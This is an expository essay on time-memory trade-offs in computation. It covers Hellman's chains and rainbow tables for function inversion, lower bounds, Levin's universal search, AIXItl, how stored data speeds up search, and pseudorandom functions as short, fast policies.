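If PSPACE is not contained in P/poly, no amount of preparation can give Merlin a policy that is both small and fast. Preparation does help with function inversion, and researchers know roughly how much. Suppose an agent sees a number y and earns a reward for answering with an x such that f(x) = y. There are N possible inputs x, and f is quick to compute but has no obvious shortcut for working backwards. Examples are finding a cipher's secret key from a known message and recovering a password from the scrambled form, or hash, that a website stores.

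The agent can try every x until one fits, which takes up to N steps and almost no storage. Or it can store a table with an x for every y and find each answer in one lookup. Hellman (1980) published the first general method between these extremes in *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*.

### Three things that "space" can mean

Discussions of such trade-offs often use "space" or "memory" loosely. Stored information is what the agent brings into deployment, including its program and tables. Working memory is what it writes and erases while choosing an action. Precomputation is work done before deployment, and even a small table can require a lot of it.

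For N = 2^60, exhaustive search needs a short program, a 60-bit counter as working memory, and no precomputation. The full table needs hardly more working memory, but it contains 2^60 entries of 60 bits, or about 8.6 exabytes, and building it requires computing f on all 2^60 inputs. In *The Function-Inversion Problem*, Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan (2019) measure the size of the stored "advice" in bits, S, separately from the time to perform one inversion, T. They don't count the work of preparing the advice, because many inversions can use the same advice.

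### Hellman's chains

Assume that f maps the numbers from 1 to N into the same range and behaves like a random function.

1. Choose a random starting point x₀ and apply f repeatedly: x₁ = f(x₀), x₂ = f(x₁), and so on up to x_t.
2. Store only the pair (x₀, x_t) and discard the points in between. Do this for m starting points and sort the pairs by endpoint.
3. To invert y, check whether y is a stored endpoint. If it is, return to the start of that chain and recompute it as far as x_(t−1), whose image is y.
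4. If y is not an endpoint, check f(y), then f(f(y)), and so on, up to t checks in all. Each extra application of f means that the answer lies one place earlier in the chain.

In this way m stored pairs cover up to mt inputs, and a search takes about t steps. If f ran through all N numbers in a single cycle, one table would be enough. *Quantum lower bound for inverting a permutation with advice* (2014) explains this case for N = s², where the agent stores about s evenly spaced points of the cycle and always reaches one within about s steps. For N = 2^60, that is 2^30 stored points and 2^30 steps.

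With a random function, different inputs can have the same output. Two chains that meet are identical from then on, so the rest of the second chain covers no new points. If a table already covers mt points, a new chain of t points runs into one of them with probability about t × mt/N, or mt²/N, so adding chains is mostly wasted once mt² exceeds N. Hellman calculates that at mt² = N about 80% of the points in the table are still distinct.

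Such a table covers only about N/t inputs, or one in t. Hellman therefore builds t tables, each with its own variant of f. In table i, each step applies f and then a fixed rearrangement R_i of the output, so x_(j+1) = R_i(f(x_j)). Chains in different tables can pass through the same point without merging, because their next steps differ.

Together the t tables contain M = mt pairs, and searching all of them takes T = t × t steps. Since mt² = N,

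M = N/t and T = t², so T × M² = N².

The search sometimes reaches a stored endpoint because the path from y has merged with a chain that does not contain the answer. Hellman shows that this happens on average at most about once every two tables, which adds no more than 50% to the work.

For N = 2^60, one can choose m = t = 2^20. The agent then stores 2^40 pairs of 120 bits each, about 16.5 terabytes, slightly less than the seven-piece endgame tables in chess. Finding an answer takes 2^40 steps. At a billion evaluations of f per second, that is 18 minutes, whereas trying all inputs would take 37 years.

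The precomputation takes 2^60 steps, as many as one complete exhaustive search. A search finds the answer halfway through on average, so the tables save time overall only if the agent has to invert f more than about twice.

The tables also miss some inputs. If each of the t tables covers 0.8/t of the inputs independently, together they cover 1 − e^(−0.8), or 55%. To cover all 2^60 inputs, the agent would need about 52 times as many tables and 52 times as long to search them. Hellman tested the independence assumption on a version of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), then the US standard cipher, with its key shortened to 10 bits. Twenty tables covered 81.3% of the 1,024 keys, against a prediction of 80.7%.

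Hellman designed a machine to attack the full DES, which has a 56-bit key. It would cost about $4 million and, after a year of precomputation, find 100 keys a day. Its tables would take up 10^13 bits on 10,000 magnetic tapes. Each of the 100 tape drives would need only 10^7 bits of fast memory, enough for one table at a time, so the tables would be ten thousand times larger than the drives' combined fast memory.

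All this preparation is for one particular f. In *Dynamic and Optimal Function Inversion in the Small-Time Regime*, Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul (2026) mention that password crackers widely used "rainbow tables", a variant of Hellman's method, and that this is one reason salting became standard practice. A salt is a random string that a website adds to each password before hashing it. Each salt in effect creates a new function, so an attacker would need new tables for every one.

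### Functions that are not random

Some functions ruin Hellman's scheme. If half of all inputs share one output, for example, chains merge almost immediately. In 1991 Amos Fiat and Moni Naor extended the method to every function. Dinur, Golovnev and colleagues (2026), in *Function Inversion Reporting*, state their result in terms of q, the probability that two random inputs have the same output. Ignoring logarithmic factors, as in all the trade-offs that follow,

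T × S² = N³ × q.

For a random function q is about 2/N, which gives Hellman's curve again. For other functions the agent can store answers for the most common outputs separately. At most S outputs can have more than N/S inputs each, and once these are excluded q is at most about 1/S. The trade-off becomes T × S³ = N³. With N = 2^60 and equal storage and time, the agent needs 2^45 of each, compared with 2^40 on Hellman's curve.

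When y has several possible inputs, different tables may return different ones, so strictly speaking they implement different policies. Dinur and colleagues remove this difficulty with a method that finds every x with f(x) = y. If there are k of them, it takes

T = N³/S³ + k × N²/S².

An agent that finds all the answers and returns the smallest follows exactly the same policy as one that tries the inputs in order. For a random function with N = 2^60, probably no output has more than about 20 inputs, so finding them all takes little extra work.

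Extra knowledge about f can help much more. In 3SUM-Indexing, someone preprocesses a list of n integers, and the agent must then find two that add up to a given y. This is an inversion problem with N = n² inputs, one for each pair, and the Fiat–Naor method gives T × S³ = n⁶. In *Improved Time-Space Tradeoffs for 3SUM-Indexing* (2025), Dinur and Golovnev use the fact that the outputs are sums to reach T × S = n^2.5. With n = 2^30 and S = 2^48, this reduces the time from 2^36 steps to 2^27.

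Finding a short program is an inversion problem. Let f run a program for a limited time and return what it prints. The shortest input that f maps to a given string is then a program whose length is the string's K^t. Hirahara, Ilango and Williams adapted the Fiat–Naor method to find such programs. Brute force takes about 2^ℓ trials to find a shortest description of ℓ bits, while their circuits have size about 2^(4ℓ/5), times a factor polynomial in the time limit. For ℓ = 60, ignoring that factor, this is 2^48 instead of 2^60. Enough precomputation therefore makes the search faster, though it remains exponential.

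### How much better could an inverter be?

Andrew Yao proved in 1990 that S × T must be at least about N. This can be proved by compression. Suppose S stored bits and T evaluations of f are enough to invert any permutation f of N elements, meaning a function that maps each input to a different output. Then a permutation can be described by the S bits and a list of its values that omits about N/T values the inverter can recover from the rest. Most permutations have no description much shorter than the full list, so the S bits must make up for the omitted values, which means S is at least about N/T.

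For permutations, a version of the chain method reaches this limit, but for functions in general there is a gap. With N = 2^60, Yao's bound would allow 2^30 bits and 2^30 steps, while Hellman's method needs about 2^40 of each. Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan note that this gap matters for AES-128, a widely used cipher with 128-bit keys. The best known attack with precomputation needs about 2^86 bits and 2^86 steps, which is probably beyond any realistic attacker. An attack that matched Yao's bound would need 2^64 of each, which they consider an alarmingly narrow margin.

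Elad Barkan, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir proved that no method in a class that includes Hellman's tables and rainbow tables can beat T × S² = N². Upper and lower bounds already match for another class, which *Revisiting Time-Space Tradeoffs for Function Inversion* calls guess-and-check. A guess-and-check inverter chooses in advance all the inputs on which it will evaluate f, and its answer must be one of them.

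Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan explain why stronger lower bounds are hard to prove. They use a result from the 1970s by Leslie Valiant, who studied circuits whose size is linear in the input length n and whose depth is logarithmic. He showed how to rearrange any such circuit so that each output bit depends on only a few input bits and a small set of common bits shared by all the outputs. Suppose a circuit of this kind takes the complete table of f as input and outputs the complete table of answers. The common bits can serve as the agent's stored advice, and the few input bits correspond to the points where it must evaluate f. The circuit would therefore yield an inverter that chooses all its evaluations at once, so a proof that every such inverter needs many evaluations, even with a lot of advice, would prove that no such circuit exists. A much smaller improvement on Yao's bound would still give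 new lower bounds in Valiant's model of common bits.

In September 2026, *Sumset Structure in Local Computation* (2026) listed superlinear lower bounds for circuits of logarithmic depth among the field's open problems, and *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) still treated them as open in October. In November, OpenAI proved a superlinear lower bound for finding duplicates in a list that holds for circuits of any depth. This weakens the argument that a strong lower bound for inverters must be out of reach, but it does not prove such a bound, because inverter bounds imply circuit bounds and not the reverse.

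Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul are the first to match Yao's bound for general functions, though only for very fast answers. Their method stores N log N/t bits and answers in about t steps, for t up to about log N/log log N. For N = 2^60 this limit is about 10, so the method saves at most about a factor of ten over a full table, ignoring constant factors. It prevents chains from overlapping by recording, for each y, which of several functions determines the chain's next step. This record takes about N log log N bits, which is practical only if the agent stores a great deal anyway.

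Yao's bound applies only to agents that use f as a black box, meaning they can evaluate it but not analyse its code. If f(x) = x + 1, an agent that can analyse the code can invert f by subtracting one. Nobody has proved that DES or AES lacks a comparable shortcut.

### Long computations in little working memory

Yao's and Hellman's results concern stored information, while Williams's (2025) concerns working memory. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* proves that any computation of t steps on a Turing machine with several tapes can also run in space of about √(t log t). For 50 years, the best general bound had been t/log t.

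The proof divides the computation into t/b blocks of b steps. Each block needs the results of only a few earlier blocks, because a tape head cannot move far in b steps. One can therefore arrange the computation as a tree, with the last block at the root and the blocks it needs as its children, and so on. The obvious way to evaluate the tree keeps about b bits at each of up to t/b levels, or t bits in all. James Cook and Ian Mertz had found an algorithm that reuses the same b bits at every level, plus about log b bits per level to keep track of its place. The total is about

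b + (t/b) × log b,

and with b = √(t log t) both terms are about √(t log t).

For a computation of 2^40 steps, this is about 6.6 million bits, up to a constant factor. But the tree algorithm evaluates an algebraic extension of each block's function, which takes time exponential in b. If the constant in the exponent were 1, a single evaluation would take 2 to the power of 6.6 million steps, far more than Lloyd's limit of about 2^399 for the universe. Williams leaves open whether a milder tradeoff between time and memory is possible.

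Asadi and Cleve (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling*, have since found a polynomial-time algorithm for evaluating such trees in slightly more memory. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the size of the written-out tree, which includes a table for the function at every node. For Williams's trees that size is exponential in b, so the simulation still takes exponential time.

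The theorem also does not shorten programs. The simulation needs the original program and a simulator of fixed length, so K stays about the same, while the time term in Kt rises from 40 bits to several million. Any tables the agent brings with it count as input and stay the same size. The theorem does not directly help an agent that looks things up in large tables, either. On a machine that can jump to any address, the proof works only if one can calculate the pattern of jumps in advance. Converting other programs to tape machines can square their running time, in which case taking the square root saves no memory.

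### A planner that forgets where it has been

*Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues, October 2026) gives a more practical example of exchanging working memory for time. In a planning task, a program must find a sequence of actions that leads from a given state to a goal. Standard planners store every state they generate, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of objects. The paper's search procedure, the scout, stores only its current path.

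The scout follows a set of rules written for one type of task, such as stacking blocks. Under most rules, every permitted step must work, so the scout never has to reconsider its choice. A "choose" rule marks a decision where possibly only one option works. The scout then tries the options in turn and backtracks when one fails. In Peg Solitaire, the learned policy has five rules, two of which choose the next jump.

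A checker first proves that the rules cannot run forever. Drexler and colleagues show that no combination of the scout's internal mode and the quantities its rules refer to can then occur twice on the same path. The number of combinations is polynomial in the number of objects, so the path's length is too, and the scout needs only polynomial memory. The search can be slow, however, because if a path contains k real choices with up to B options each, the scout may have to try about B^k sequences. The scout also cannot solve puzzles whose shortest solution is exponentially long, such as the Towers of Hanoi.

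Drexler and colleagues had the language model GPT-6 Astra write the rules, then tested them on two benchmarks with limits of 30 minutes and 8,000 MiB of memory per task. The scout solved 850 of 900 tasks on the first and 859 of 990 on the second. Levitron, the best of the three existing planners they tested, solved 630 and 768. Two variants of the scout give up the guarantee of polynomial memory to avoid repeating work. One, which stores the choice points it has explored, solved 851 and 875 tasks. The other, which stores every state it has explored, solved 852 and 876.

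Most of the scout's lead comes from tasks where it doesn't need to search. On the types of task whose rules contain no choices, it solved all 810 in the first benchmark and 676 of 690 in the second. On the ten types in the second benchmark that do need choices, it solved 183 of 300, while Levitron solved 237. In these tests, storing choice points was usually worth the extra memory. It raised the scout's total on those ten types to 199 and increased peak memory by at most 291 MiB, while storing every state increased it by up to 1,819 MiB.

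The rules also required precomputation. Learning them took between about four minutes and eleven hours per type of task and cost between $1.07 and $72.56, while the general planners had no such preparation. So the scout's advantage over the planners comes partly from work done in advance, as in Hellman's method.

### One policy, many implementations

For N = 2^60, an agent can carry out the single policy "return the smallest x with f(x) = y" in very different ways. The figures below assume 2,000 bits of code and count each evaluation of f or table lookup as one step. The figures for Hellman's chains leave out the factor of about 52 for covering every input and the small amount of extra work needed to find every answer.

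| Implementation | Stored bits | Steps per action | Precomputation | Bits + log₂ of steps (for Kt) | Bits + steps (for KT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 2,000 | 1.2 × 10^18 | none | 2,060 | 1.2 × 10^18 |
| Chains, t = 2^25 | 4.1 × 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 2^60 steps | 4.1 × 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^15 |
| Chains, t = 2^22 | 3.3 × 10^13 | 1.8 × 10^13 | 2^60 steps | 3.3 × 10^13 | 5.1 × 10^13 |
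| Chains, t = 2^20 | 1.3 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 2^60 steps | 1.3 × 10^14 | 1.3 × 10^14 |
| Chains, t = 2^10 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 1.0 × 10^6 | 2^60 steps | 1.4 × 10^17 | 1.4 × 10^17 |
| Full table | 6.9 × 10^19 | 1 | 2^60 steps | 6.9 × 10^19 | 6.9 × 10^19 |

Exhaustive search, the slowest method in the table, determines the values of both K and Kt. Chains of about four million steps determine the value of KT, because KT weights bits and steps equally. An agent that had to answer within a millisecond could not use chains that long. A reader cannot tell from any of these values that the other implementations exist.

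K^t comes closer if the time limit t is allowed to vary. For this policy, the known upper bound on K^t is 6.9 × 10^19 bits when the agent has only one step, about 10^14 bits when it has 10^12 steps, and 2,000 bits once it has time to try every input. These bounds describe the best known tradeoff between stored information and running time. They omit working memory and the 2^60 steps of precomputation used for every point except exhaustive search.

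## Universal search and what stored information buys

Hellman's tables work for only one function f, so an agent that has to invert a different function must build new tables. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search that needs no preparation and handles every task whose answers a program can check. Its code is a few lines long. On any task it is slower than the best possible solver by at most a constant factor, but that factor doubles with each additional bit of the solver's length, so nobody can use the method as it stands.

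### Running every program at once

Suppose we have two algorithms for a problem and don't know which will be faster. If a computer alternates between them, one step at a time, it takes at most twice as long as the faster one would alone. *Algorithmic Information Theory* starts from this case and extends it to all programs. Infinitely many programs cannot have equal shares of the time, so a program of l bits gets a share of 2^(−l), and each extra bit halves the share. If no program is the beginning of another, the shares add up to at most 1, by the same Kraft–McMillan inequality that limits Harwood's codewords.

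A computer that does one thing at a time can run the search in rounds, which *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes as follows.

1. Start with a budget of t = 2 steps.
2. Run every program of l ≤ log₂ t bits for t × 2^(−l) steps, and check any answer it gives.
3. Stop if an answer passes the check. Otherwise double t and repeat step 2.

Suppose some program of L bits finds the answer and checks it in T steps. It finishes in the first round in which t × 2^(−L) ≥ T, or t ≥ 2^L × T. Since t only doubles from round to round, it is then still below 2^(L+1) × T. One round costs at most t steps, and all the rounds so far cost less than 2t, so

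time of the search < 2t < 4 × 2^L × T.

The search may stop sooner if another program happens to produce a correct answer first.

For a solver of L = 100 bits, the length of 12 or 13 characters of text, 2^L is about 1.3 × 10^30. If the solver runs in a microsecond, the search could take 4 × 10^16 years, even without the factor of 4. That is about three million times the age of the universe. A program of 399 bits, or 50 characters, would have run for about one step by the time the search had used all of Lloyd's 10^120 operations.

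The factor does not depend on the instance, however, so the search time grows at the same rate as the best solver's. If satisfiability has a polynomial-time algorithm, Levin's search already finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time, even though nobody knows what that algorithm is. The search also can't take much longer than trying every answer, because the programs it runs include one for each answer that prints it.

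As a policy, the search takes a task and its checker as the observation and returns the first answer that passes. A few thousand bits of code are enough for all checkable tasks that have an answer. If each task has exactly one correct answer, a skilled agent that always finds it has the same policy as the search. K depends only on the policy, so it is the same for both. Real experts make mistakes, which take extra bits to describe, so by plain K the search would look simpler than the expert.

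Levin's search depends on a fast checker because most of the programs it runs produce nonsense. Hernández-Orallo extends it to tasks and policies with random results, where checking is harder because a policy can succeed once by luck. In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Marcus Hutter replaces the check with a proof. His algorithm looks for proofs that some program computes the right function within a stated time, and meanwhile runs the program with the best time bound found so far. According to *The New AI*, this reduces the factor 2^L to 1 + ε, where ε can be as small as one likes. The search for proofs adds a constant number of steps, which may again be huge. But most of this work depends on the problem and not on the instance, so an agent could do it once in advance and store the program it finds.

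### AIXItl, a universal search that acts

Levin's search answers separate questions, whereas AIXI, also due to Hutter, is an idealised agent that acts in an unknown environment. It considers every computable environment, weights each by 2^(−l), where l is the length of its program in bits, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward under this mixture. The definition is short, but no algorithm can carry it out. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that AIXI is not even limit computable, which means that no algorithm can produce guesses that always eventually settle on AIXI's action. They also construct a limit-computable version that comes within ε of the best expected reward, but an observer could not tell when its guesses had settled.

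Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI. AIXItl considers only policies whose programs are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per action. Each candidate outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward. Before acting, AIXItl searches all proofs of up to l_P bits and keeps the candidates that provably never overestimate their future reward. To choose each action, it runs all the remaining candidates and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. Its choices are therefore at least as good, by AIXI's measure of expected reward, as those of any candidate that passes the proof test.

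An earlier paper by Hutter, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the running times. Up to constant factors, the preparation takes l_P² × 2^(l_P) steps and each action takes 2^l × t. With l = 100 and t = 10^6, each action takes about 10^36 steps. If the proofs can be up to 1,000 bits long (l_P = 1,000), the preparation takes about 10^307 steps.

AIXItl's program hardly grows with these limits, because it only has to include their values. Raising l from 100 bits to ten million, enough for a small neural network, adds 17 bits to the description and multiplies the bound on computation time per action by 2^9,999,900. K therefore stays at a few thousand bits even when AIXItl has to match every ten-million-bit agent that has a suitable proof.

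### How past data shorten a search

The factor 2^L applies to a searcher with no experience. Ray Solomonoff, who worked out a detailed proof of Levin's bound, pointed out that earlier tasks can help with later ones, because the searcher can give a short name to a subroutine that keeps proving useful. Programs that use the subroutine then become shorter, and the search reaches them sooner. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes such a search, which reuses programs it found for earlier tasks.

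Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, calculate how much time such experience can save. They model a solver as a system that moves from state to state at random, as a language model does when it reasons one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Let h be a path from the problem to a solution, T(h) its number of steps, and ν(h) the probability that the system takes it. They define the "proper time" of the solver as

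τ = min T(h)/ν(h), over all paths h to a solution.

Dividing by the probability prevents a lucky guess from counting as speed. Finding an n-bit input by brute force takes up to 2^n trials. A machine that first guesses k of the bits has only 2^(n−k) trials left, but its guess is right with probability 2^(−k), so τ is 2^n with or without the guess. A machine that writes programs at random produces the right L-bit solver with probability 2^(−L), so its proper time is about 2^L × T, as in Levin's bound.

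A deterministic search can achieve this time by always extending the partial path with the lowest ratio of length to probability. When it reaches the solution, the number of steps in each explored branch is at most τ times that branch's probability. The probabilities of separate branches add up to at most 1, so the search has extended at most τ partial paths. Sampling complete attempts can be far slower, because a system with even a small chance of entering an endless loop has an infinite expected running time.

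Now suppose the system learns from data D, which changes the probability of the path h from ν(h) to ν(h|D). For a given path, T(h) cancels, and

log₂(speed-up) = log₂ ν(h|D) − log₂ ν(h) = I_ν(h : D).

A path of probability ν(h) takes −log₂ ν(h) bits to write down in a code suited to the system, so I_ν is the number of bits by which the data shorten the description of the solution. For the best possible compressor, I_ν becomes K(h) − K(h|D), the algorithmic information that the data and the solution share.

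If past data reduce the description of the 100-bit solver to 40 bits, the search becomes 2^60 times faster. The microsecond problem then takes 13 days instead of 4 × 10^16 years. A prompt has the same effect as training data, so ten relevant bits of advice can make a search about a thousand times faster.

As Achille and Soatto acknowledge, the theorem follows from a line of algebra once proper time is defined. The substantive part is the proof that a search can achieve that time. A system that uses its probabilities less well, for example by sampling until something works, may gain much less from the same data.

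They also derive a limit on how much training data can speed up solving a new task. If the training examples and the new task are independent samples from one process q, the examples are useful only for the information they provide about q. The examples and the task therefore share at most K(q) bits of information, and the speed-up is at most 2^K(q). This means that data from a process with a very short description can provide only a small speed-up.

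This limit is loose, since a process with a K of 1,000 bits allows a speed-up of about 10^301. It also applies to an ideal compressor with unlimited time, and real systems can gain from data that would barely help such a compressor. For example, the seven-piece endgame tables in chess share at most a few thousand bits of information with any other data, because their K is no larger than that, yet they save a player a lot of computation.

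### A law relating memory to time

Achille and Soatto estimate how the speed-up grows with stored information by assuming a generalised form of Hilberg's law, a pattern observed in natural language. Under this assumption, the information shared between a text of n tokens and its continuation of m tokens is proportional to n^β + m^β − (n + m)^β, for some β between 0 and 1.

They show that a simple process behaves this way. Imagine an endless list of random yes-or-no facts that texts mention with very unequal frequencies, following a power law. A text of n tokens then mentions about n^β different facts, and an agent that has stored a fact never has to guess it again. With M bits of storage and nothing wasted, an agent can keep the facts from about M^(1/β) tokens. If the training text is much longer than the solution, then, up to constants,

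log₂(speed-up) = T(h)^β − T(h)/M^(1/β − 1).

The first term is the largest speed-up that any amount of storage can achieve, and the second is the shortfall with M bits of storage. Achille and Soatto take β to be about 0.8 for natural language, so the exponent of M is 0.25, and the shortfall halves each time storage grows sixteenfold. With all constants set to 1 and a solution of 10,000 tokens, the maximum is 1,585 bits. The shortfall is 100 bits at M = 10^8 and 50 bits at M = 1.6 × 10^9. Each further bit of speed-up therefore takes more storage than the last, but it still halves the time.

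The formula assumes that the agent knows in advance which facts will be useful. An agent that has to find this out as it reads needs a constant factor more memory. The amount of training data required is also less certain than the paper suggests. For β = 0.8, keeping the shortfall constant requires the data to grow as the fifth power of the solution's length, which gives 10^20 tokens for a solution of length 10,000. Achille and Soatto's own example uses a power of 1.25, which gives about 100,000 tokens. They call this a clear underestimate for training from scratch.

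### Success without learning

The equation between information and speed also implies that an agent with enough time doesn't need to learn. If an untrained search would find the solution in 2^60 steps, an agent limited to 2^40 steps per task must have learned at least 20 bits of information about the solution to find it. An agent allowed 2^60 steps can score perfectly without having learned anything.

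If a training reward counts only correct answers, with no penalty for computation, brute force earns the maximum reward. Achille and Soatto call a system that succeeds this way a savant. They expect that as models and time budgets grow together, the information a model has to learn will first rise and then fall. Their argument gives only the minimum a model must learn, though, and a model with ample time might still learn much more. To prevent savants, they propose subtracting a penalty proportional to log τ from the reward, and mention that developers of reasoning models already use similar penalties to reduce costs.

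All of this assumes that the agent can check its answers. Achille and Soatto admit that the restriction is narrow, because in most real problems an agent also has to learn what counts as success. If rewards come in degrees and nobody knows the maximum, the agent also needs a rule for when to stop. They use one by the economist Martin Weitzman, in which each unexplored option gets an index z, the reward already in hand at which exploring the option would just pay for itself:

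expected value of max(R − z, 0) = cost of exploring.

If exploring an option lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and yields a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability, the option's index z satisfies ½ × (10 − z) = 1, so z = 8. The agent explores options from the highest index down and stops once its best reward so far is at least as high as every remaining index. This rule is optimal when the options are independent and the agent knows the probabilities, which it would usually have to learn.

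### Grasp and grind

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, separates stored information, extra input and running time, and does not require the agent to have a checker. An agent begins in some state r, which contains its stored information. It receives an input of at most λ bits about the task, such as a hint, and performs some amount of work, counted in steps. An outside evaluator scores the result. For a given score, the least work w_r(λ) is the smallest number of steps in which the agent can reach it with a suitable input of at most λ bits. The "work-bounded complexity" is the inverse,

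K_r(w) = min { λ : w_r(λ) ≤ w },

the length of the shortest input with which the agent succeeds within w steps. For a bare universal machine that runs its input as a program, this is K^t with t = w.

Suppose an agent has to find a particular string of 40 bits and can only test candidates in order. The input gives the first λ bits of the string, and the target is the last candidate in the order. Then

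w_r(λ) = 2^(40−λ) and K_r(w) = 40 − log₂ w, with log₂ w rounded down.

With no hint, the agent needs 2^40 tests, about 1.1 trillion. If it has time for only a billion tests, it needs an 11-bit hint, and if it has time for only a million, it needs 21 bits. The string looks more complex to an agent with less time, although a short program could find it from the test alone, given enough time.

Sunehag calls the scores an agent can reach at each work budget, with λ fixed, its "grasp". Braun's ratings for one chess network at different search limits are an example. One agent has a better grasp than another if it can reach every score the other can with no more work, and some with less. If one agent scores higher on a small budget and the other on a large one, neither has the better grasp overall. Success through a great deal of work despite low grasp is "grind", and Levin's search is an extreme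 case. It would eventually solve every checkable task, but it solves almost nothing within any practical work budget.

Sunehag measures what a piece of stored information contributes by comparing two states that differ only in that piece. If the least work is lower with the piece, the piece is "work-reducing information", and its value is the number of steps saved. This value depends on the rest of the agent. For example, endgame tables could save a plain minimax program an enormous amount of work, but they hardly help Stockfish.

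Producing the stored information also takes work. The "acquisition depth" of a capability is the least work a given system needs to produce a state with that capability, using an input at most s bits longer than the shortest description of such a state. In Sunehag's example, there are n workers and n roles, and each role has exactly one suitable worker. Each trial tests one worker in one role, and finding the whole assignment takes n(n − 1)/2 trials in the worst case, or 4,950 for 100 workers. An agent that has stored the assignment can then fill any role in one action.

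A training run with a short enough input gives an upper bound on acquisition depth. A lower bound is much harder to establish, because it requires proving that no other way of producing such a state would take less work.

### Is length the price of speed?

Sunehag, like Achille and Soatto, says that agents often use longer programs to gain speed. Achille and Soatto give the example of an animal that could learn the laws of physics and calculate how a feather falls. It may survive better by remembering how fast feathers fall, even though this rule fails in a vacuum. If such cases are typical, agents rarely do best by running the most compressed version of a policy.

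Sunehag uses a small version of the diagonal construction applied earlier to devices within Lloyd's limits to prove that a fast agent sometimes has to store much more information than a slow one. Take T yes-or-no questions and a limit on the number of steps per question that grows as a fixed power of T. Sunehag chooses the first table of answers that no program shorter than T/2 bits produces within that limit. As before, a short program can generate the table if it has enough time. But an agent that starts from the same saved state for each question must store at least T/2 bits to answer within the limit. For eight billion questions, that is half a gigabyte, compared with perhaps a few thousand bits for the slow program.

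A program can also be made much faster with almost no extra stored information. Another of Sunehag's examples is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, each cell becomes the sum of itself and its right-hand neighbour, where 1 + 1 counts as 0. The task is to find the value of the first cell after T steps. Simulating every step takes T(T + 1)/2 updates, or 524,800 for T = 1,024. After two steps, the first of any three neighbouring cells holds the sum of the outer two, because the middle one has been added twice and cancels out. Repeating the argument shows that when T is a power of 2, the answer is the sum of the first cell and the cell T places to its right. A program that scans the row and adds these two values takes about T steps, and its length does not depend on T. The binary rule for Nim is a similar shortcut.

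When an agent does need extra bits to run faster, the time saved per bit varies enormously. An agent that stores Levin's 100-bit solver doesn't have to search for it, so 100 bits cut the running time by a factor of about 10^30. In the 40-bit search, each bit of the hint halves the work. With Hellman's chains, an agent that already stores 16.5 terabytes has to store another 16.5 terabytes to cut its time to a quarter. This is the best method known, but one that needs less extra storage might exist.

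The claim therefore holds for tasks whose only known short program is an exhaustive search, which include most of the difficult cases so far. It doesn't hold for thermostats, Nim or the row of cells, where a very short program is also fast. The claim is about programs rather than policies, since the K of a policy is the same whichever program an agent runs.

How many bits are worth adding depends on how often the agent will use them. Sunehag describes a search over routines z that minimises

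W(z) + γ × |z|,

where W(z) is the total work on a set of training tasks, |z| is the length of the routine in bits, and γ is the price of a bit in steps. The chosen routine saves at least γ steps for every bit it contains, compared with having no routine. More tasks make longer routines worthwhile, though a routine that saves work on the training tasks may not help with later ones.

To be worthwhile, a stored component must also save more steps than it takes to build and maintain. If building it takes C steps, maintaining it takes κ steps per task, and using it saves Δ steps per task, it yields a net saving after C/(Δ − κ) tasks, provided that Δ is larger than κ. If the agent needs it ever more rarely, as on tasks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, any constant maintenance per task eventually exceeds the savings. For work that has to be done only once, such as generating the seven-piece chess tables,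 the short, slow program can be the better choice.

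## Pseudorandom policies: short and fast, with no visible goal

Most of the difficult policies so far have had programs that are short but slow. Even if we admit only policies with a program that is both short and fast, the argument from physical limits still requires that such policies look goal-directed, and cryptography provides one that does not.

In 1950 Alan Turing described a small program on a Manchester computer that took a sixteen-figure number and returned a different one within two seconds. He challenged people to learn enough about the program from its outputs to predict what it would return for a new number. Bogdanov and Rosen's survey *Pseudorandom Functions* opens with this challenge.

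### A tree that nobody stores

A pseudorandom function takes a secret key s and an input x and returns F_s(x). Anyone with the key can compute it quickly, but without the key, nobody can efficiently distinguish it from a function drawn at random from all possible ones, even by choosing each input after seeing the earlier outputs. Writing down a truly random function that returns ℓ bits for each k-bit input takes ℓ × 2^k bits, the same oversized table as before.

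In 1984, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed how to build pseudorandom functions in *How to Construct Random Functions*. Their construction needs a generator G that stretches 256 random bits into 512 bits that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses.

1. Draw a 256-bit key s at random and write it at the root of a binary tree.
2. Apply G to the root's label. The left half of the result, G_0(s), is the label of the left child, and the right half, G_1(s), is the label of the right child.
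3. Read the input one bit at a time, going left for 0 and right for 1, and apply G again at each node.
4. Return the label of the leaf at the end of the path.

For the input 010, this gives F_s(010) = G_0(G_1(G_0(s))).

This construction gives a policy for an agent that receives up to 300 binary observations. The agent appends a 1 to its history, then adds zeros until the string has 301 bits, and its action is the first bit of F_s for that string. Without the padding, the path for a short history would be the start of the path for a longer one, and its action might reveal something about later labels. The tree has 2^301 leaves, or about 4 × 10^90, but choosing an action takes only the 301 applications of G along one path, and the agent can discard each label once it has the next.

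Suppose the code takes 10,000 bits and each application of G takes 100,000 steps. The agent then stores 10,256 bits, including the key, and needs about 3 × 10^7 steps per action, or 0.03 seconds at a billion steps per second. The only precomputation is drawing the key. K and K^t for t = 10^8 are both at most 10,256. Kt is at most 10,281, KT is at most about 3 × 10^7, and a circuit for the policy needs roughly 3 × 10^7 gates. The search-free chess network from 2024 stores about 400,000 times as many bits as this agent and performs about 14,000 times as many operations per move.

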